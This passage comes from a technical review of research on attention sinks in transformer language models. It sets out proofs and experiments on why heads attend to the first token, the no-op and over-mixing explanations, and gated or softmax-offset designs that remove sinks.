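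3. Now suppose that some ordinary token gives BOS less than $1-\varepsilon$. The others then share at least $\varepsilon$, and one of them, $z$, gets at least some fixed weight $\gamma$. It follows that $\lVert Vz\rVert\le 4\eta/\gamma$, so the value matrix has almost erased $z$.
4. If this happens in more than a negligible fraction of texts, it must happen to many different tokens. Among them are two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ by a fixed amount in one content entry and are otherwise the same. This pair exists for whichever content entry we choose.
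5. Put each of these tokens between BOS and a trigger $t$. The required outputs are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which differ by a fixed amount. But the model has almost erased $z$ and $z'$, and the value of BOS is also tiny. Both outputs are therefore close to multiples of $Vt$, so they lie almost on one line. Since there are at least two content entries, we can choose one whose direction doesn't lie along that line. The model then can't produce both outputs, which contradicts its small loss.

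For example, if the loss is 0.001 and an ordinary token puts 10% of its attention on another token, that other token's value vector can have a length of at most 0.04, which is far too short to carry its content to the trigger.

The proof needs an extra step for tokens after the trigger, because they could also attend to the trigger. The trigger's value can't be small, since a trigger in second position must reproduce its own vector. Later tokens can therefore give it a weight of at most $4\eta/(1-2\eta)$, or about 4% for a loss of 0.01. If they also gave little weight to BOS, they would have to attend to ordinary tokens. Moving the trigger to the end of the text would then produce the case that the proof has already excluded.

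The theorem doesn't depend on the exponential in softmax. Ran-Milo notes that the same argument works for any attention whose weights add up to at least some fixed amount and in which adding a token never increases the weight of an existing one. This agrees well with Gu and colleagues' results. Their sigmoid models had many sinks with normalized weights, which meet both conditions, and almost none without normalization.

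### Solving the task without a sink

In Ran-Milo's alternative, the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, replaces softmax. Write $t_i$ for the entry that marks token $i$ as a trigger and $o_i$ for the one that marks it as ordinary. With suitable query and key matrices, the weights are

$$\alpha_{ik}=\frac{\max\left(0,\;t_i\,(t_k+o_k)\right)}{i-1}$$

At an ordinary token, $t_i$ is 0, so every weight and the output are zero. At the trigger, $t_i$ is 1, so the score is 1 for every token after BOS and 0 for BOS. In the four-token example, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each get a weight of 1/3, which gives the required average. The model makes no error and never attends to BOS.

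The design divides by $i-1$ because ReLU weights would otherwise produce a sum instead of an average. This doesn't restore softmax's requirement that the weights sum to one, since weights that are all zero stay zero after the division.

Ran-Milo then trained both kinds of model on texts of 16 tokens. When the trigger was in eighth position, the one-layer softmax model gave BOS nearly all the attention at every position except the eighth. This hardly varied across 1,000 test texts. The ReLU model solved the task about equally well while giving almost no attention to BOS. Ran-Milo reports that Guo and colleagues also found that sinks vanish when ReLU replaces softmax.

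These experiments support the idea more broadly than the proof alone does. Given its constants, the proof guarantees BOS 90% of the attention in 95% of these texts only if the loss is below one millionth. Sinks formed even though Ran-Milo stopped training once the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01.

### How far the theorem reaches

The second theorem, for models with several layers, guarantees much less. If the loss is small enough and the trigger comes third or later, then in nearly all texts at least one token other than the trigger gives BOS almost all of its attention in at least one layer. The proof uses only the second token, which can attend only to BOS and itself. A model could therefore satisfy the theorem with one such token in one layer, without having a sink that attracts most tokens in most heads.

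The guarantee also weakens quickly with depth. If the second token puts at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention on itself in each of $D$ layers, the proof guarantees only that at least $\varepsilon^D$ of its content survives. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 0.0001 for four layers and $10^{-32}$ for 32 layers. The proof applies only if the loss is even smaller than $\varepsilon^D$, which no real model could achieve.

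The theorem covers one head per layer and leaves out residual connections and feed-forward networks. Ran-Milo's experiments with deeper models included residual connections and several heads per layer. In a softmax model with two layers and two heads per layer, all four heads had strong sinks. In one with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention, while others had clear sinks. The ReLU versions of these models had no sinks.

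The theorem also assumes a worst-case loss, which counts an error on one very rare text as heavily as an error on every text. Language models are ordinarily trained to minimize the average loss, so a trained model could make rare errors that the theorem rules out. The theorem further requires the output to be exactly zero. In a real model, a small unwanted output might do no harm, or other heads or the feed-forward network could correct it.

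Most importantly, the theorem assumes that a softmax head must sometimes output zero and sometimes pass on content. It shows that a head like this needs a sink, but not that predicting text requires such heads. The apostrophe head is evidence that they exist, but not that most sinks serve to let a head do nothing.

### When a head can form a sink

Súkeník and colleagues first asked when the query and key matrices can make a group of tokens attend to BOS at all. If two tokens have exactly opposite vectors, any matrix that makes one attend more to BOS than to some other token makes its opposite attend less to BOS than to that other token, so the two can't share a sink.

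To state the general condition, let $z_0$ be the vector of BOS and $W$ the query and key matrices combined. Token $j$ prefers BOS to token $i$ if $z_j^\top W(z_0-z_i)>0$. Súkeník and colleagues proved that some $W$ achieves this for a whole group of tokens exactly if two conditions hold. There must be a direction $u$ that makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with every token in the group, and a direction $v$ that does the same with every difference $z_0-z_i$. If both exist, a very simple matrix is enough. With $W=uv^\top$,

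$$z_j^{\top}W(z_0-z_i)=(u\cdot z_j)\,\bigl(v\cdot(z_0-z_i)\bigr)>0$$

because both factors are positive. Multiplying $W$ by a large number then makes the preference as strong as needed.

A model can meet both conditions by keeping every other token at more than 90 degrees to BOS, since $u=-z_0$ and $v=z_0$ then satisfy them. Súkeník and colleagues measured the angles between BOS and 256 other tokens in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, on stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia text and code. In the middle layers, all of these tokens were at least 90 degrees from BOS, so every head there could form a sink for any group of them. This helps explain how sinks can be so common, but it doesn't explain why a head would form one.

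### A sink as the only way to output zero

A head could also output zero without a sink. It could divide its attention between tokens whose values cancel, such as (1, 2) and (−1, −2), or a token whose value is zero could attend to itself. Súkeník and colleagues looked for conditions that rule out both.

They consider a head that must output zero for some tokens and copy an earlier token's vector for others. They assume that the value of BOS is zero and that the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs, so the value matrix $V$ maps a combination of token vectors to zero only if the combination is itself zero. They also assume that the token vectors in each text are either linearly independent or all on the same side of some plane through the origin.

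The proof is short. If the output for a token is zero, then, summing over all the tokens it can attend to except BOS,

$$0=\sum_j\alpha_jVx_j=V\sum_j\alpha_jx_j\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\sum_j\alpha_jx_j=0$$

Attention weights can't be negative, so a weighted sum of vectors on the same side of a plane is zero only if every weight is zero. The same is true of linearly independent vectors. For the head to output zero, these weights must therefore be zero, so the token gives BOS its full attention.

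The converse is almost trivial, since a head that attends fully to a token with a value of zero outputs zero. Súkeník and colleagues add that a head with a sink must also produce nonzero output for other tokens. If its output were always zero, weight decay would push its matrices to zero, making all attention scores equal and leaving no sink.

They report that the conditions on the token vectors and the value matrix hold in trained models. All tokens do lie on the same side of a plane if they point away from BOS, but the condition on the value matrix is harder to carry over to real models. The proof covers a layer with one head and square matrices. In a layer with 32 heads, each head's values usually have only 1/32 as many entries as a token's vector. Such a head must lose information about many directions, so a nonzero combination of tokens could still produce an output of zero. Trained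 heads may not ever make use of this, and the small value norms of sinks suggest that most don't need to.

Súkeník and colleagues also object to an assumption behind Ran-Milo's theorem. The proof moves tokens from a long text into a text of two or three tokens. This works only if any pair of vectors that can occur at, say, positions 500 and 900 can also occur at positions 2 and 3. This assumption holds in Ran-Milo's task, where content is independent of position, but in a real model a token's vector also depends on its position and the text before it.

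Súkeník and colleagues' proof never moves a token, so it doesn't need this assumption, and they show that Ran-Milo's main theorem follows from a more general version of their result. But they assume that the value of BOS is zero and that the model is the best possible one, whereas Ran-Milo derives the small value of BOS from the task and allows small errors. Both papers define doing nothing as an output of zero. If a token may instead update itself with its own information, diagonal attention becomes an alternative to the sink.

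### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

A head that gives one token most of its attention may still produce a substantial update. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of sink that look the same in the attention weights. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, so attending to it suppresses the update. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so every token that attends to it receives nearly the same update.

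They derive how small the value of a no-op sink must be. Suppose a token gives the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is at most $\delta$ long. The other tokens contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink's own contribution can't be longer than $\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}$. Dividing by its weight gives

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

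If the sink receives 0.9 of the attention, the longest value has norm 10 and the output has norm at most 0.1, then the sink's value norm is at most $(0.1+1)/0.9$, or 1.22. The limit falls to 0.20 if the sink receives 0.99 of the attention. It rises to 2.6 at 0.8 and to 23.7 at 0.3, the usual threshold for the sink rate. This last limit has no effect, because no value has a norm above 10. A head that only just meets the threshold can therefore output almost nothing only if the values of different tokens cancel.

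Fesser and colleagues trained small models on one task for each kind of sink. In the no-op task, a single head had to output zero for tokens that pointed in a certain direction and reproduce all the others. Every run they tested produced a sink with a value near zero, rather than values that cancelled out. One direction dominated the combined query-key matrix, much as in the simple matrix $uv^\top$ of Súkeník and colleagues. In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to add a rotated copy of one selected token to all the others. One layer learned to attend almost entirely to the selected token, whose value vector was about as long as any other token's.

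Their evidence from large trained models comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, one group of sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had values less than a fifth of normal length. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had values of normal length and gave all tokens nearly the same update. When Fesser and colleagues set the first group's values to zero, the final patch representations hardly changed, but giving these sinks an ordinary value was disruptive. Removing the second group's contribution did affect the representations. Replacing this group's values with those of other sinks did much less harm than replacing them with ordinary values, so part of what these sinks broadcast may be a fixed signal rather than information about the image.

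It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Tokens in a vision transformer can attend to each other in both directions, so a sink can collect information from the whole image and pass it on. The causal mask prevents the first token of a text from doing this, so it could broadcast only a fixed vector or information about itself. The small values found on sinks in language models fit a no-op much better than a broadcast. A sink in the middle of a text would have more to pass on, but the secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found have small values as well.

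### Where the two explanations differ

The two explanations are compatible in one sense. A head that outputs almost nothing for a token also mixes almost nothing into it, so a sink would limit mixing by making the head a no-op. Barbero and colleagues present the apostrophe head as part of their case for over-mixing. The no-op account also explains why a model would use sinks instead of making all its heads weaker, which the over-mixing explanation leaves open.

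The over-mixing and no-op views differ on why a small output is useful, which leads to different predictions. On the over-mixing view, even a relevant update can be harmful, because many such updates across layers make tokens too similar. The no-op view is that the update would be harmful because it is irrelevant, even in a model with a single layer.

| Test | If sinks prevent over-mixing | If sinks let a head do nothing |
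|---|---|---|
| One layer and short texts | Little need for sinks | Sinks if the head must sometimes output nothing |
| Many layers, with every head useful at every token | Strong sinks | Few or no sinks |
| Attention output reduced equally for all tokens | Weaker sinks | Sinks about as strong as before |
| Different tokens in the same text | Sink attention depends mainly on how much there is to mix | Sink attention depends on whether the head's function applies |
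| Longer training texts | Stronger sinks | Little change, unless heads are needed less often |

The one-layer results favour the no-op account. Ran-Milo's model formed a nearly perfect sink with one layer and 16 tokens, where over-mixing can hardly be a problem. But the task required a zero output at every position except one, so the experiment could not show whether a model would also form sinks for another reason.

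The apostrophe head and the Llama 2 head also behave as the no-op account predicts, since their attention to the first token depends on the text and not just on its length. The same account could explain why the first token received less attention in computer code than in any other kind of text Khalil measured. If many heads are active on code and dormant on prose, as the Llama 2 head is, the sink should receive less attention on code. One example doesn't show that many such heads exist, but counting them would be straightforward.

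A more direct test would be to reduce the attention output equally for all tokens. Noci and colleagues' scaling factor does this, which limits mixing without giving a head a new way to turn off its output for particular tokens. If over-mixing causes sinks, models trained with a small factor should form fewer of them. No published study seems to have compared sink rates in this way.

The over-mixing explanation accounts better for the effect of context length, since sinks were almost absent from the models that Barbero and colleagues trained on texts of 128 tokens. A head that responds to apostrophes has nothing to do at most tokens of a short text either, so under the no-op account we would expect sinks there too. Ran-Milo's experiments show that sinks can form on short texts. The 128-token models may not have learned such specialized heads, but we can't tell from the sink rate alone.

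## When denser attention makes tokens more alike (2026)

The over-mixing explanation assumes that the more widely a head spreads its attention, the more alike the tokens become. The collapse theorems of 2021 to 2024 support this mainly for simplified networks. A real layer also has a residual connection and a learned matrix that transforms the head's average. Súkeník and colleagues worked out how a single head changes the similarity of tokens when both are present, and measured the effect in trained models. They found that denser attention doesn't have to make tokens more alike, but that it usually does in trained models.

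### From diagonal to even attention

They describe each token, after normalization, as $Z_i=\bar z+\epsilon_i$. Here $\bar z$ is the average token vector and $\epsilon_i$ is the part that sets token $i$ apart. Before normalization the token's vector is $\beta Z_i$, so a larger $\beta$ means a stronger residual connection. The matrix $W$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Each token gives a share $1-\lambda$ of its attention to itself and spreads the remaining $\lambda$ evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Its new vector is

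$$Y_i=\beta Z_i+(1-\lambda)\,WZ_i+\frac{\lambda}{i}\sum_{k\le i}WZ_k$$

This is diagonal attention when $\lambda=0$ and completely even attention when $\lambda=1$.

Their measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two token vectors, averaged over all pairs. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. One massive activation can't dominate this average, as it can the distance from the mean or the entropy behind compression valleys, because a vector's length doesn't affect its angles. In a text of 256 tokens, the first token also belongs to fewer than 1% of the pairs.

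The result, Theorem 5.1, depends on what $W$ does to the difference $D=Z_i-Z_j$ between two tokens. Define

$$a=\mathbb E\left[D^\top W D\right],\qquad b=\mathbb E\,\lVert WD\rVert^2$$

The number $a$ is positive if $W$ tends to send a difference roughly in its own direction, and negative if $W$ tends to reverse it. The number $b$ measures how much of the difference remains in the head's output. Provided that the tokens' dot products are positive on average, which is normal in trained models, there are two clear cases:

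- If $\beta a>0$, similarity rises steadily as attention becomes more even.
- If $\beta a+b<0$, similarity falls steadily.

If $\beta a$ is negative but $\beta a+b$ is positive, the theorem gives no general answer. As $\lambda$ grows, the dot products between tokens increase, but the vectors first shorten and then lengthen, so their cosine can rise or fall. The theorem also assumes that a token's statistics don't depend on its position, and it approximates the average cosine by a ratio of averages.

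### The simplest case

Suppose $W$ multiplies every vector by a number $w$, and the individual parts $\epsilon_i$ are independent and equally spread in all directions. The first condition then reduces to $w>0$, and the second to $-\beta<w<0$.

A token late in the text shows why. The individual parts of many tokens average out to almost nothing, so even attention returns little more than $w\bar z$. This gives

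$$Y_i\approx(\beta+w)\,\bar z+\bigl(\beta+(1-\lambda)w\bigr)\,\epsilon_i$$

The factor on the shared part $\bar z$ doesn't depend on $\lambda$. The factor on the token's own part changes from $\beta+w$ under diagonal attention to $\beta$ under even attention. If $w$ is positive, the own part shrinks relative to the shared part. If $w$ is between $-\beta$ and 0, the head subtracts from both parts under diagonal attention but only from the shared part under even attention, so even attention leaves the tokens more distinct.

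The table uses $\beta=1$ and gives the shared and individual parts equal length, so that two tokens start with a similarity of 0.5.

| $w$ | Factor on shared part | Similarity, diagonal | Similarity, halfway | Similarity, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last row falls in the undecided range. Halfway between the two patterns, the head cancels each token's own part exactly, and all late tokens point in the same direction.

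In the first row, evenly spread attention leaves the token's own part at its original size, because the residual connection carries it forward in full, but the shared part grows. When normalization scales the vector back to a fixed length, the own part drops from 71% of that length to 55%. Tokens become more alike in the sense that individual information takes up less of each vector, though it is still present.

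We can add a sink to the same calculation. If every token gives a share $s$ of its attention to a first token with a value of zero and spreads the rest evenly, the factor on the shared part becomes $\beta+(1-s)w$ and the factor on each token's own part is $\beta$. For $w=0.5$, a sink weight of 0.9 lowers the similarity from 0.69 to 0.52. For $w=-0.5$, the same sink raises it from 0.20 to 0.47. In both cases the sink brings similarity back towards its starting value of 0.5, so whether it protects tokens from becoming more alike depends on $W$.

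### A value matrix that undoes the mixing

Some matrices can cancel the effect of even attention altogether. Take three tokens $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ at right angles to each other, and let $W$ leave $z_1$ as it is, turn $z_2$ into $z_2-z_1$ and turn $z_3$ into $z_3-z_2$. If the third token attends evenly to all three, it receives

$$\tfrac13\bigl(z_1+(z_2-z_1)+(z_3-z_2)\bigr)=\tfrac13\,z_3$$

The other two tokens likewise receive multiples of themselves. No token ever changes direction, however many layers follow.

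Súkeník and colleagues prove that such a matrix exists for any text whose token vectors are linearly independent, even with residual connections and normalization. But the matrix has to be chosen to fit that text, while a trained head uses the same $W$ for every text. Súkeník and colleagues also don't expect training to arrive at this solution. It is therefore more useful to ask what the matrices of trained heads do on ordinary text.

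### Measurements in four models

Súkeník and colleagues examined Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B on 50 sequences from C4, a public collection of web text. Their approximation of the average similarity was very close to the measured value, both on average and for most individual heads.

For Llama 3 8B, they compared the tokens before a head acts with the tokens after adding its output under three attention patterns. Averaged over all heads, the order from least to most alike was:

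1. diagonal attention
2. the original tokens, with no output added
3. the attention pattern that the model had learned
4. even attention

The learned pattern raised similarity only slightly, while even attention raised it a lot. The learned pattern had a larger effect in heads where it was already close to even. The same was true for the other models and datasets.

About half of the heads meet the theorem's first condition, which guarantees that similarity rises, and few meet the second. The theorem therefore does not cover many of the heads, so the claim that similarity rises in *most* heads depends partly on the direct measurements.

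The second condition also depends on the size of a head's output. With $\beta=1$, a head with $w=-2$ is outside the range and a head with $w=-0.2$ is inside it, although both reverse differences. When comparing patterns, Súkeník and colleagues rescaled each head's output to match the size of the token vectors, reasoning that a layer adds up the outputs of many heads. If the count of heads uses the same rescaling, it will include fewer heads of the second kind than it would at their natural size.

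This is the best evidence so far for the over-mixing explanation's premise that tokens would become noticeably more alike if trained heads spread their attention evenly. It is weaker evidence that models *need* sparse attention, because training shaped each $W$ alongside the sparse pattern it works with. A model with even attention from the start might have learned different matrices.

The position of diagonal attention in the list poses a difficulty for the over-mixing explanation. A perfect sink with a value of zero leaves the tokens unchanged, but diagonal attention made them less alike, so it would be the better pattern if keeping tokens distinct were all that mattered.

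### Why a sink rather than diagonal attention

Some heads do have diagonal attention. Súkeník and colleagues counted the heads in which at least 40% of all attention goes from tokens to themselves, and found 6% in GPT-2 Medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama figure is only about six of 1,024 heads, but that is more than a tenth of the model's heads that lack a sink. This implies that over 94% of its heads had a sink by the same 40% criterion.

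They attribute the difference to a sink needing smaller weights. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared entries of the query and key matrices. For a given combined matrix, the minimum of this sum is twice the total of its singular values, so a matrix that acts strongly in many directions incurs a larger penalty than one that acts in a single direction.

Suppose $N$ tokens have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the preferred token must outscore every other token by $\kappa$. A sink needs only one direction, with a singular value of $\kappa\sqrt N$, because every query has to match the same key. Diagonal attention needs $N$ directions, each with a singular value of $\kappa$, because every query has to match only its own key. With 64 tokens, the singular values sum to $8\kappa$ for a sink and $64\kappa$ for diagonal attention. With 1,024 tokens, the sums are $32\kappa$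 and $1{,}024\kappa$.

Gu and colleagues' training runs only partly fit this account. Stronger weight decay raised the sink rate up to a point, as one would expect if sinks incurred a smaller weight-decay penalty than the alternatives, but sinks also formed without weight decay. This doesn't refute the account, since training may favour simple matrices even without a penalty, but it means weight decay can't be the only reason sinks form.

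The two patterns also differ in what they add to a token. A sink with a value of zero adds nothing, while diagonal attention adds $WZ_i$, a transformed copy of the token itself. If that copy isn't useful, the sink is clearly better. If it is useful, a model with a sink has to produce it in the feed-forward network, which takes additional weights. Súkeník and colleagues analyse this second case, which is more favourable to diagonal attention.

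### Longer texts and similar tokens

In the first task, each word is either dormant or copying. The layer must double the vector of a dormant word and add the preceding token's vector to that of a copying word. Copying words attend to the preceding token under both attention patterns. Dormant words attend to the BOS token in one pattern, where the feed-forward network does the doubling, and to themselves in the other.

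Diagonal attention gets expensive here because the same weights have to serve dormant and copying words at every position. Suppose the same word occurs at positions $t-1$ and $t$. If it is dormant, the second occurrence must prefer position $t$. If it is a copying word, the second occurrence must prefer position $t-1$. The two keys differ only in their position vectors. Let $g(t)$ be the amount by which a dormant word's score for position $t$ exceeds a copying word's score for it. Then $g$ has to rise by some fixed amount from each position to the next:

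$$g(t)-g(t-1)\ge c\qquad\text{and so}\qquad g(T)-g(2)\ge c\,(T-2)$$

All position vectors have the same length, so the query and key matrices must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A sink avoids this growth because dormant words only need a high score for the BOS token, and that score can be the same at every position.

With well-chosen position vectors, whose number of entries grows slowly with the length of the text, the cost of the sink grows only like $\log T$, while the cost of diagonal attention grows like $T$. Súkeník and colleagues also trained single layers on the task with each pattern. At the growth rates they measured above 100 tokens, doubling the length of the text adds about 6% to the cost with a sink and about 92% with diagonal attention.

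The second task is more general. Dormant tokens come in $C$ groups. Each one consists of a direction common to its group and a small individual part, whose length is a fraction $\delta$ of the whole vector. A copying token collects the average of the earlier dormant tokens in its group, much as the last piece of a word might gather the pieces before it. A sink is certain to be cheaper if

$$\frac{12\kappa C}{\sqrt d}+5\,(r+C)<\frac{\kappa}{\delta^2\sqrt d}\,r_{\text{eff}}$$

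where $d$ is the number of entries in a token's vector and $r$ is the number of independent directions among the individual parts. The effective number $r_{\text{eff}}$ gives less weight to directions in which tokens of the same group hardly differ. The left side is an upper limit on the cost of the sink and the right side a lower limit on the cost of diagonal attention. When $\delta$ is small, a token can hardly tell itself from the rest of its group, and picking itself out takes large weights. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the right side by 25.

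The guarantee covers only groups of similar tokens. Since $r_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $r$, the condition can hold only if $\delta^2<\kappa/(5\sqrt d)$. If $\kappa=10$, which is enough to put about 96% of the attention on one token among a thousand, $\delta$ must be below 0.45 for vectors with 100 entries, as in the experiment on this task. With 4,096 entries, as in Llama 3 8B, $\delta$ must be below 0.18, so the tokens of a group have to be nearly identical. Above this limit the sink may still be cheaper, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Súkeník and colleagues also don't prove that diagonal attention is ever the cheaper pattern. That would require a lower limit on the sink's cost, which they only conjecture.

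### Relative positions

These cost theorems assume that the model adds a position vector to each token, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Gemma instead use RoPE, whose rotations make scores depend on the distance between tokens. Súkeník and colleagues leave a rigorous comparison for RoPE to later work. They show that the rotations don't change the cost of any one matrix, but the same two matrices have to work at every position.

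The difference may matter more than this suggests. With RoPE, a dormant word can favour a distance of zero and a copying word a distance of one, using the same weights throughout the text. $g$ then doesn't have to increase from one position to the next, so the argument that diagonal attention becomes harder to achieve in longer texts no longer applies. Distance could also help distinguish a token from near-identical tokens elsewhere in the text.

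Yet Llama 3.1 8B uses RoPE and has far fewer diagonal heads than GPT-2 Medium, so the difficulty of producing diagonal attention is an uncertain explanation for the models in which sinks are most common. The other reason for preferring a sink doesn't depend on how a model encodes position. A head with diagonal attention always adds something to a token, even when no update is useful, which returns to the idea that heads need a way to do nothing.

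### Adding the same vector to every token

Some sinks have values that aren't close to zero. Fesser and colleagues proved a lemma about what happens when the value is large. If all tokens give the sink the same weight and give no weight to any other token, the head adds the same vector to each of them. The mean moves by that vector too, so each token's distance from the mean doesn't change.

Real heads come close to this without reaching it. Let $S$ be the spread of the tokens, the root of their mean squared distance from the mean, and let $S'$ be the spread after the update. If every token gives the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, the proof's decomposition of the update leads to

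$$\lvert S'-S\rvert\le\sigma_\alpha\lVert v_s\rVert+\varepsilon\,V_{\max}$$

Here $\sigma_\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the weights on the sink, $v_s$ is the sink's value and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. The lemma gives only an upper limit on the new spread, but the same steps also limit how far it can fall. Suppose the sink gets at least 95% of every token's attention, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and its value has length 5 while the longest value has length 10. The spread then changes by at most 0.55, and the sink accounts for only 0.05 of that 0.55.

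A sink with a large value is harmless by this measure but not by the cosine, as in the earlier example of two tokens that received the same vector ten times and ended up nearly parallel. Normalization makes the cosine the more relevant measure for the next layer. But if the shared vector is the same in every text, as it is when a BOS token supplies it, later layers can learn to ignore its direction. A high average cosine therefore does not prove that a model has lost information, and this also applies to the measurements in the four models.

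### What happens over many layers

Theorem 5.1 describes a single application of one attention head. Súkeník and colleagues point out that its effects would add up across layers if the same condition held in every layer and the model had no feed-forward networks. Real models have these networks, which can amplify differences between tokens, and the outputs of heads in the same layer can offset one another. Replacing the attention of one head at a time also doesn't show what would happen if every layer received tokens that earlier layers had already made more alike. Súkeník and colleagues list how similarity develops across layers as an open question.

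Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, analyzes many layers together but keeps only their attention matrices. People often use a matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions, to predict the effect of multiplying by it repeatedly. With a causal mask, the eigenvalues of an attention matrix are the weights that tokens give to themselves.

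Eigenvalues can be a poor guide to how quickly differences between tokens vanish when the attention matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not at right angles. Suppose every token attends only to the one before it, and the first token attends to itself. Token values of (0, 1, 2, 3) become (0, 0, 1, 2) after one layer, (0, 0, 0, 1) after two, and (0, 0, 0, 0) after three. The differences take three layers to vanish, although every eigenvalue except the first token's is zero, which would suggest that they vanish after one.

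To track the differences that remain, Li subtracts from each attention matrix $A$ the matrix $P$ in which every token attends only to the first. Because of the mask, $AP=PA=P$, and it follows that

$$A^k=P+(A-P)^k$$

The same holds for a product of different layers. Without residual connections, repeated attention therefore approaches $P$, a perfect sink in which every token attends only to the first. The powers of $A-P$ give exactly the part that has not yet collapsed.

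Li averaged the attention matrices of all heads in each layer and multiplied them over the full depth of three models. After the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the deviation was 0.0005, compared with about $10^{-11}$ predicted from the eigenvalues. After the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, it was about $10^{-21}$, compared with a predicted $10^{-32}$. Differences between tokens shrink much more slowly than predicted, but with attention alone they still disappear. When Li roughly approximated the residual connection by averaging each layer's attention with the token's old vector, the deviation in GPT-2 after 12 layers was 0.41. Li concludes that tokens don't collapse once residual connections are included.

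Li also calls sinks "transient dampers", based on the Kreiss constant of $A-P$, which indicates how strongly deviations can grow before they fade. As a baseline, Li shuffled each token's attention weights among the tokens it can attend to. The constant was significantly below this baseline in 125 of 144 heads in GPT-2, 330 of 384 in Pythia 410M and 1,021 of 1,024 in Llama 3 8B. The few heads above it tend to attend to the previous token.

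This is closer to evidence against the idea that sinks hold back mixing. A head with a strong sink has an attention matrix close to $P$, so $A-P$ has little left to amplify. Damping here means that the head's output differs little between tokens. Consistent with this, deviations in GPT-2 without residual connections faded faster with the learned attention than with the shuffled weights.

Li's average, which stands in for the residual connection, doesn't settle the matter either, because the analysis leaves out the value matrices. Under this average, a token that attends fully to the first token loses half of its difference from it in each layer. In a real model, the first token's value vector is close to zero, so the attending token would keep nearly all of that difference.

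Two of Li's experiments bear more directly on what sinks are for. In one, the input was a BOS token followed by two copies of a random sequence. Induction heads continue repeated passages by attending to whatever followed the current token last time. These heads attended to the BOS token during the first copy, but during the second, 84% to 93% of their attention went to the matching positions. A token in the second copy has more earlier text to mix with, so a sink that depended on the amount of mixing should have been stronger there. Instead, the heads moved most of their attention away from the sink once there was a repeated passage to continue, as the no-op account predicts.

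In the other experiment, Li suppressed the three entries that carry the massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, attention to the BOS token fell from 68% to 5%. The freed attention spread out over the text, while the diagonal's share stayed near 4%. The average entropy rose from the equivalent of an even split over about 4 tokens to one over about 47. Without its sink, this model therefore moves towards the dense attention that makes tokens more alike in Súkeník and colleagues' measurements. In GPT-2 and Pythia 410M, the same change left the sinks in place.

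Li did not measure how similar the tokens were afterwards. The loss in Llama 3 8B rose from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Suppressing three random entries raised the loss by no more than 0.18. GPT-2 and Pythia also became much worse although they kept their sinks, so at least part of the damage must come from losing the massive activations. The experiment can't show how much the extra mixing contributed.

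## Models trained without sinks (2025–2026)

Since 2025, developers have trained large language models with almost no attention sinks, which offers another way to test what sinks are for. If sinks limit mixing, a good model without them should limit mixing by other means. If sinks only let heads do nothing, any other way to switch off a head should make them unnecessary. These predictions overlap, so the most informative models have only a partial substitute for sinks, such as a way to reduce mixing overall but not to switch off individual heads.

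### A gate on each head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token's own vector:

$$\tilde z_i^{(h)}=\sigma\left(W_g^{(h)}x_i\right)\odot z_i^{(h)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's normalized vector, $W_g^{(h)}$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the four-token example without a sink, the head's output was (1.54, 2.46). A gate of 0.08 on both entries shrinks it to (0.12, 0.20), about as short as the output with a sink, without changing the attention weights.

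The researchers compared more than 30 variants. Their larger models had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active for any one token, and their smaller ones had 1.7 billion. The longest runs used 3.5 trillion tokens. In a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. The gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra heads instead lowered perplexity only to 5.95. A smaller gate, with a single value per head, added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.79.

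The gate may improve perplexity by adding a nonlinear step rather than by removing the sink. In an ordinary head, the output matrix directly follows the value matrix, so together they can do no more than a single matrix. A gate between them removes this limit. Qiu and colleagues also tested a different nonlinear step, normalizing each head's output. This lowered perplexity to 5.85, which is about two thirds of the improvement from the gate.

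This result seems to conflict with the idea that heads need a way to output nothing. Normalization rescales a short output to a fixed length, so a head can no longer do nothing by attending to a token with a small value vector, yet the model still improved. Its heads may have produced a constant vector that later layers learned to ignore, but the paper's main comparison of attention patterns doesn't include this model.

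### A learned entry in the softmax denominator

GPT-OSS removes the sink by a different route. Each head has a learned number $b$, which adds one extra entry to the softmax denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

The extra entry takes up attention weight but has no value vector, so it contributes nothing to the output. It resembles the extra key that Gu and colleagues tried, except that $b$ is the same for every query. The learned term would also explain why Park and colleagues found almost no first-token sinks in GPT-OSS 20B.

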